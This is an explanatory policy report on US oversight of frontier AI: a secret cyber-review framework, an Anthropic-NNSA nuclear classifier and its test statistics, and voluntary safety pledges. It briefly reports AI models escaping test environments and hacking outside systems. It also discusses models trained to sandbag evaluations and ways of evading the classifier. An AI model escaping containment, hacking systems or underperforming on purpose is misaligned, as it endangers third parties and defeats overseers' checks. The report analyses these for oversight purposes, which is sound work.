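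Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its complaint describes the government's 30 days of access as "exclusive", but the order doesn't use that word. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to order a response by the end of September, arguing that the information would soon be out of date because new models were already going through the review.

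The White House science office responded within two weeks of the lawsuit with 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. They revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had joined the discussions, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

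All four agencies refused the request on 30 October, in a letter sent on their behalf. They had found 30 records and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
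| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The draft order is dated three days after the cancelled ceremony. The government named it as the record covering the framework's legal authority, so the public can't read the legal reasoning either.

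Some of these grounds look stronger than others. A list of a developer's customers could plausibly be confidential. The national security ground is harder to accept for the framework, because that exemption protects only properly classified information and an official had called the document unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or may consider only certain passages secret, but they released none of it and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The internal deliberation ground also seems hard to apply to a finished document that officials had already gone over with outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

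### Has any company used it?

No company appears to have said publicly that it took a covered frontier model through the finished framework, but several did something similar before the framework existed. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. About 20 partners got the model on 26 June (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*), and the public got it 13 days later. Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model to a small group of approved defenders and infrastructure providers, and Google said in July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

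OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most likely case since then of a review under the framework. On 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company began releasing the model the next day, at first only to businesses. The timing fits, because officials had finished the framework a month earlier, but Altman's remark doesn't establish that the review followed the framework or lasted 30 days.

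The withheld messages are better evidence. According to the index, they told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to "a covered model". The last is dated 17 September, almost seven weeks after the framework was completed, so at least one developer was almost certainly using the procedure for choosing partners after that point. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the rules. It is not known which developers received the messages or whether any of them also gave the government its 30 days.

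### How much of this needs to be secret?

One reason for secrecy is that the benchmark could help attackers. Its tasks might be based on real flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. This is a good reason to keep the tasks classified, but a weaker reason to hide a general description of the threshold. OpenAI publishes its own definition of a Critical hacking ability, and the UK AI Security Institute has described its hardest test network in some detail, apparently without giving attackers much they could use.

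Developers might also game a public threshold. A company could train a model to do badly on the official tasks while keeping most of its hacking ability, or release one that scores just below the threshold, so the exact tasks and scores need protection. But gaming makes less sense in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because a company that wants to avoid review can decline to submit its model. It would need to game the test only if it wanted credit for cooperating without the delay of a review. The companies with the most reason to do that are the large developers that officials invited to the White House.

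The names of trusted partners may deserve protection too. If they were published, criminals would learn which banks or utilities had early access to a powerful hacking tool, and a developer's rivals would learn who its customers were. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners would cause neither problem.

Despite these reasons, there are two drawbacks. Outsiders can't check whether officials apply the criteria consistently, so they couldn't tell if a company that had angered the White House got a slower decision than a favoured rival. Protect Democracy also points out that independent evaluators can't find out whether the review tests for known failures, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. They therefore can't warn the government if those tests are missing.

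Newcomers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. This probably matters little to developers at present, since few companies are close to building a covered frontier model. It matters more to a hospital network or water utility that wants early access to find its own weak points. It doesn't know whether it must have security-cleared staff, be a certain size or just have an existing contract with the right AI company. By September companies were eager to become trusted partners but confused about how, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so an organisation that officials turn down can't use it to challenge the decision in court.

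On balance, secrecy is justified for the test tasks, the exact scores and most partners' names, but not for the procedure. Protect Democracy accepts much of this division, since it has said it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Officials could black out a sensitive paragraph and publish the rest of the seven pages.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

In October, Mingyan Liu published a Federation of American Scientists proposal to open up the process without declassifying the tests. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the benchmark. But these are all government agencies working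 in secret, so the worry about mistakes remains.

Under the proposal, the Department of War would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit organisations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government authorises them. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions those partners perform.

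According to the proposal, another assessor would take time and resources, but the burden would be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, facilities and staff. That is plausible for money, but the effect on time depends on when the assessment takes place. If the assessors examined Heron before its designation, they would lengthen a stage for which the order sets no deadline, and the company might have to apply earlier or launch later. If they worked during the 30 days, they would have to share that short period with the government's own reviewers. They could save time by checking the benchmark once instead of repeating the tests on every model, but they would then miss mistakes in individual cases.

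The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to accuse their sponsor of favouritism. Public criteria for trusted partners would do more to reduce favouritism, without requiring a new assessor or delaying model releases.

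## A safeguard built jointly by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

Secrecy was also an obstacle when Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude to help make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic needed help to recognise dangerous questions reliably, but NNSA, part of the Energy Department, could not share its classified knowledge. By August 2025 they had built a classifier together. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the classified information behind them, and Anthropic turned the list into software.

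A simple keyword filter would not have been enough, because the physics behind power reactors also applies to weapons. A filter that flagged every mention of enriched uranium would catch engineering students, journalists and people arguing about energy policy. Anthropic gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse. A more lenient filter might miss someone with a real weapons project.

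### A year of testing in secret

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic disclosed the work that November and said it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, helped prepare Claude for government use.

The secure environment mattered because a specialist's questions can be as revealing as the answers. Someone who knows how a weapon works will ask about the parts that are hard to get right, and will follow up when an answer comes close. Company staff might have been able to read those questions on Anthropic's ordinary servers, whereas NNSA's specialists could presumably ask whatever they liked in a Top Secret environment.

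They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests. The public therefore can't tell whether either model gave NNSA's testers meaningful help.

The work was voluntary even by a strict standard. It began about six months before President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, and the memorandum was not addressed to companies.

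### Turning secrets into warning signs

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard. NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.

People can use a list like this without knowing the secrets behind it. A customs service can ask airline staff to report certain combinations of ticket and luggage without telling them which smuggling case the combinations came from. The staff couldn't have written the list and may not understand every item, but they can still act on it. Anthropic likewise needed to know that a certain kind of question was alarming, but not the correct answer.

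NNSA had to decide how much detail to include in its list of indicators. A vague list would protect its secrets but flag a lot of innocent people. A precise one would show anyone who obtained it which steps NNSA considers most important and which wording to avoid. Anthropic has sensibly not published the indicators, but this prevents outsiders from judging how well NNSA handled the tradeoff.

A list also goes out of date. As models improve, new kinds of questions may become dangerous, and Anthropic can't work out which ones without the knowledge that NNSA withheld. Anthropic can run the safeguard alone but needs the agency's help to keep it current.

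### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. Testing it on real conversations would have been most realistic, but Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified.

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations instead. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle. Anthropic said that bridging the gap between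 a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If some prompts were used for both, or if NNSA's comments on them shaped later versions, the classifier had in effect been tuned on part of its test. Anthropic did not say whether it had kept a separate set of prompts for the final test.

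### How much zero false alarms can prove

Anthropic said the lack of false alarms suggested that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to support such a broad conclusion.

Anthropic did not publish the number of benign prompts, but its percentages allow a good estimate. The classifier mislabelled 3.8% of all the prompts, and every one of those was harmful. It also missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, then:

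0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and only about 80 benign.

If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *r* of harmless nuclear conversations, the chance that it raises no false alarms on 80 of them is (1 − *r*)^80. That chance is 45% if *r* is 1%, and it falls to 5% only when *r* reaches about 3.7%. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 3.7% for conversations that resemble the test prompts.

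Even a small false-alarm rate matters when real threats are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. If the classifier performs as well as it did in testing, it catches about 95 of the 100.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of a perfect score on 80 benign prompts | False alarms in a million conversations | Flagged conversations that are harmful |
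|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | 45% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 92% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 100 | About half |

The published result is consistent with any of the three lower false-alarm rates and doesn't firmly exclude the highest. At the highest rate, reviewers would read hundreds of harmless conversations for every dangerous one, compared with about one at the lowest. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Real attempts may also be much rarer than one in 10,000. If they were one in 100,000, even the best classifier in the table would raise about ten false alarms for each real threat it caught.

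The test does rule out a crude filter, because a classifier that flagged a tenth of harmless nuclear conversations would almost certainly have flagged at least one of the 80 in the test.

How much the missed 5.2% matters depends on what the classifier is for. Anthropic described using it to monitor conversations, and did not say that it blocks answers. If someone asks 20 harmful questions and the classifier has an independent 5.2% chance of missing each one, there is about a 66% chance that at least one gets past it, but the person would also set off about 19 warnings. A monitoring system can therefore tolerate some misses that would defeat a system meant to block every dangerous answer. The calculation overstates how many warnings a skilled attacker would set off, though, because a disguise that works once will probably work again.

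### Performance on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were more ambiguous than the invented prompts, which had been clearly harmful or clearly benign. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Its false-alarm rate in real traffic is therefore above zero, although Anthropic has not published a figure.

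A second system caught these mistakes. It reviews several flagged conversations together, a process Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, and the extra context showed that people were discussing current events. Combining the two systems is a good way to deal with rare threats, because the first can work quickly and flag conversations fairly readily if the second checks them carefully. In the example above, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 95 harmful ones. If the second system cleared 99% of the harmless ones and kept all the harmful ones, about nine in ten of the remaining conversations would be harmful. It is not known whether Anthropic's second system is close to that accurate.

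The best evidence that the classifier catches harmful requests in practice comes from an accidental test. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is more convincing than the synthetic test because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. Still, Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any, and it has not described a case in which the classifier caught someone actually trying to build a weapon.

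### Was there a danger to guard against?

One objection to the project is that nobody has shown publicly that Claude could give meaningful help with a nuclear weapon. NNSA's findings are secret, and a model that never learned the most sensitive facts might be of little help. In that case the classifier would mostly flag requests that Claude couldn't fulfill.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, offers some support for this objection. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), based on workshops with nuclear experts, concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It says that determining whether AI could substantially increase nuclear risks is "inherently difficult", and suggests that it may be better to focus on the physical and digital security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can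 do.

But the Forum studied theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, partly because progress on weapons development would have required highly classified information. Its conclusions therefore have little bearing on how much a model could help someone who already had the material, such as a government with a secret weapons programme. NNSA is in a much better position to judge that, but it hasn't made its view public.

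Anthropic justifies the work as a precaution. It argues that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether the models can provide dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company can't assess the nuclear risk alone. This is a reasonable case for building an inexpensive safeguard before anyone has proved the danger, though the case would be weaker if the safeguard were expensive. It doesn't establish that the classifier has prevented any harm.

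Such partnerships also raise the worry that private companies might leak the sensitive government information they receive or find other uses for it. Anthropic's answer is that NNSA controlled what it shared. The agency withheld classified information and wrote the list so that Anthropic's team could see it. This addresses much of the problem, but a leaked copy of the list could still help people evade the classifier, and the risk of a leak grows with every company that receives it.

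Users might instead worry that the partnership gives the government their conversations. The tests avoided this by using synthetic prompts. When Anthropic described the classifier, it did not say whether it would report a user to the authorities if their flagged conversations still looked dangerous after review.

### Did other developers adopt it?

In August 2025, Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a "blueprint" that any developer could use to build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

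There is little public evidence that any of them did. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum linked to Anthropic's account, but only as an example of one possible safeguard, classifiers that flag keywords. The Forum named no other developer that had adopted the method, and it reported "substantial uncertainty" about what further measures were needed. It also planned to design nuclear security tests that use no classified information, which would help developers without an NNSA partnership. Other companies may have built something similar without announcing it, since they have good reason not to describe their nuclear safeguards in detail.

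Adoption may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. A company could copy the software quite quickly, but it would also need NNSA's indicators, or a list of its own, and someone qualified to check the results. If it followed the blueprint fully, NNSA's specialists would have to spend time on its models as well. Developers of open models can run a classifier on their own service, but not on copies of the model that people have downloaded.

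### What made the collaboration possible

Anthropic dealt with only one agency, so nobody had to get several departments to agree on which questions were dangerous. NNSA, with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories, had the knowledge, tested the models, wrote the list and checked the classifier. Its staff had also spent a year learning how Claude behaved before work on the classifier began.

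The hazard was also narrow. Few people talk to Claude about nuclear subjects, and experts can usually tell a question about reactor safety or cancer treatment from one about building a weapon. This distinction is harder to make in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

Nuclear conversations are rare, so false alarms would affect few customers, and the classifier cost Anthropic little business. Anthropic has reported no product delays because of it. The case therefore doesn't show that a company would accept an expensive safeguard. Anthropic probably benefited too. Axios pointed out that AI companies were racing for government contracts and that the Top Secret pilot could lead to similar partnerships with other agencies. A week before it announced the pilot, Anthropic had launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir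 to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's good relations with the government helped the project but did not last. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). On 9 March, Anthropic sued the department and other agencies (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

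The order put NNSA's future help at risk, including any tests of newer models and updates to the list, but it did not stop Anthropic from running the classifier, which was part of its own safeguards. The joint work may already have been winding down. Before the dispute, Anthropic had listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department when it announced its part in the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

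## Public pledges and whether companies keep them

When Anthropic and NNSA built their classifier, each depended on the other's work, so NNSA's specialists would soon have noticed if Anthropic had stopped sending results. A company carries out a public pledge internally, with no partner depending on the work. If it promises to guard its model weights against dishonest employees and never sets up the programme, the government may not notice, because it wasn't expecting to receive anything.

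Pledges can still cover matters that joint work can't, such as how a company runs itself every day. They also need few officials to arrange, while a testing agreement takes up the time of scarce government specialists for every model. The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord, for example, agreed to it at a White House lunch.

### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to test their models with inside and outside experts, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

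Some of these promises are easy to check, such as the promise to include AI systems in a company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. But the signatories also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues found such wording very hard to judge. Even the promise of red-teaming didn't specify how much would be enough.

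The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. A company a year behind the leaders could have signed it and released several models before any commitment applied. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made commitments on risk management, accountability and transparency. They included Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu as well as the large American developers. Their central promise was to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out the level at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Outsiders could therefore check whether a company had published its framework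 on time. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote at the Paris summit, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. But each company wrote its own framework, so it could keep the promise by publishing a lenient one.

The September 2026 accord, which fits on one page, deals with how companies supervise themselves.

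| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Content | Testing, security, information-sharing, watermarks, public reporting, research | Published frameworks for managing severe risks | Internal controls, checking team, external auditor, board committee |
| Precision | A few checkable actions among many general aims | Clear about the document, but companies set the limits | Clear about the structure, but not the standards |
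| Deadline | None | Paris summit, February 2025 | None at first; dates added in December 2026 |
| Verifier | None | None named | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord is the only one of these pledges that includes an outside auditor, who reports to the company's board. But it is narrower than the 2023 commitments, because none of its four layers involves telling the public anything.

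### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of whether companies kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

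On average, companies satisfied 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI did best with 25, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar marks | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models but got full credit |
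| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Information-sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies showed that they tested their own models this way |
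| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Weight security has two averages because the study's tables give Palantir all three points, while its text gives the company none. The commitment ranks last with either average.

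The high score for watermarks is misleading because it includes points given to companies without audio or image models. Without those points, the overall score falls from 53% to 50%. The companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on watermarks, so this was probably the best-kept promise. Many of them followed a shared industry standard for labelling content, which may have made the promise easier to keep.

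The overall score also counts support for student training as much as a programme to catch insiders stealing model weights. The promises most relevant to dangerous models cover red-teaming, information-sharing, weight security and the reporting of flaws. The ranking changes somewhat on the 12 indicators for those promises. OpenAI and Anthropic tie with 11 each, Microsoft gets eight, Google gets seven and no other company gets more than six.

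Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. Neither gap shows that signing early or joining the Forum made a company behave better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' existing business, which is plausible because the White House first approached the companies with the most powerful models. A promise to protect model weights, for example, meant little to signatories that mostly didn't develop models.

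### Limits of judging from public disclosures

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without saying so, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Silence is easiest to excuse on weight security, because describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. Still, at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

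The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Since all the evidence came from the companies, a firm with a good communications department could outscore a more careful one that published little.

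The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. That is respectable but not high for yes-or-no questions, since two scorers who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about 50%. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, which companies also read in their own favour. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI.

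The study can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but that is also advertising, so they had a reason to do it anyway. A better test would compare each company's practices before and after it signed, but no one collected that information in July 2023. The evidence is two years old, and several companies have published safety frameworks since.

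The overall picture still seems sound. A year after the first companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine also found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, and less on information-sharing and public reporting. The study's main proposal for future pledges is that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, that lists what they did about each promise and what had changed. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments, but critics can dispute the specific claims it makes.

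### The four layers of the September 2026 accord

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
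- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model being tested gets onto the open internet and starts probing another company's servers. The controls should detect and stop this. If they fail, the internal team should find out why and confirm that the fix works. The auditor might notice that the team had tested only the alarms it expected to work. The board committee matters most if the team and the auditor both raise concerns and executives want to launch the model anyway.

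This example is realistic. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published the day the companies signed, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An extra monitoring tool would not have solved that problem, but a committee that heard the warnings directly might have, if its members understood them and were willing to overrule the chief executive.

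The layers are less independent than they look. If the auditor sees only the logs that the internal team selects, and the committee sees only summaries from both, one bad decision about what to record can mislead all of them.

### Who signed

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a signatory, thought of the accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text, according to two people familiar with the meeting cited in Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). The companies' role in the drafting helps explain why the text has no penalties, but it doesn't make the accord worthless, since companies know best what they can carry out.

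OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed all three sets of pledges. Nvidia signed the 2023 commitments and xAI the Seoul ones. Microsoft and Amazon signed in both 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Two of the six companies with the highest scores for the 2023 commitments have therefore made no promise under the accord. This doesn't show that either company rejects the four layers, and Microsoft had agreed as recently as May 2026 to let CAISI test its models.

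The signatories also disagree with the administration about what the accord achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had earlier criticised Amodei, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

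The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the leaders' warning that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", though the leaders did not specify what would happen to a company responsible for either.

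On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed the accord's first dates. The White House published them that evening.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, and when the audit must finish |
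| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Who counts as independent, and what the committee can order |

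The companies are also to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). Even the firmest dates are only targets, since the White House described the measures as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

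Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This could save time, but the six Forum members that Wang and colleagues listed at the end of 2024 did not include Nvidia or xAI. They did include Microsoft and Amazon, which declined to sign the accord. Unless the membership has changed, the Forum would be passing messages about the accord to two non-members.

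### What a company could get away with

The accord's gaps would let a reluctant company meet every deadline with minimal steps. By 31 December it could name three existing employees as its safety monitoring team and hire a consultancy that already earns millions from it. It could ask the consultancy to review a single product by 2029, and announce a one-page roadmap that has one line each on cybersecurity and biosecurity and has the technical controls start working in 2030. In January it could write down its current practices as its minimum standards, and two directors could approve them in an hour.

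There's no sign that any signatory plans to do this. But a conscientious company would find it hard to prove it had done better, because nobody has set a standard for comparing companies.

The order of the deadlines makes this harder. Companies hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors would presumably use. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. An AI auditor could find that a company follows its own standards perfectly without assessing whether those standards are any good. The companies and the task force also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to watch, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the deadlines.

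At a minimum, an independent auditor would have no stake in the company and no other large contracts with it. A stricter rule would stop the company from choosing its auditor or dismissing it over an unwelcome finding. For directors, the task force could borrow stock exchanges' rules on which directors of listed companies count as independent. Those rules might not be enough at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board. A director with no business ties to Meta could still lose the seat after opposing him.

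The accord's outline also leaves open whether anyone outside a company will see the audit. If the report goes only to the board, the public will know that an audit took place but not whether the company passed. The simplest improvement would be for each company to publish the auditor's name, the questions the auditor was asked to answer, the access it had and its overall conclusion. As with government tests, the company could withhold details that would help an attacker.

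### The objection that nobody enforces it

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Past pledges give some reason for this pessimism. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Google made that promise alone, so it isn't fully comparable to a pledge made at the White House. But Wildeford concludes from it that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like and often suffer little for it. He also argues that competition pushes them to withdraw, because a company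 that keeps an expensive promise while its rivals break theirs will lose time and customers.

Wildeford still thinks pledges are worth having. Breaking one in public can provoke anger and prompt a government to act, but only if people are paying attention. Pledges may also matter in court and help legislators write better laws, and neither of these benefits depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Negligence

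To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured party generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Wildeford points out that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a precaution and experts agree that it is sensible, a developer without it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

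Suppose a signatory's model escapes from a test and damages a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers discover that the company never formed the internal team it promised, although the other five signatories did. The lawyers could use the promise to show that the company knew about the risk, and the other companies' teams to show that the precaution was practical. The company would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it to do more.

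The hospital would still have to prove that a working team would probably have prevented the damage, which could be difficult, especially if the team's powers were never defined. A vague promise such as "protecting children" is also weak evidence of what reasonable care requires.

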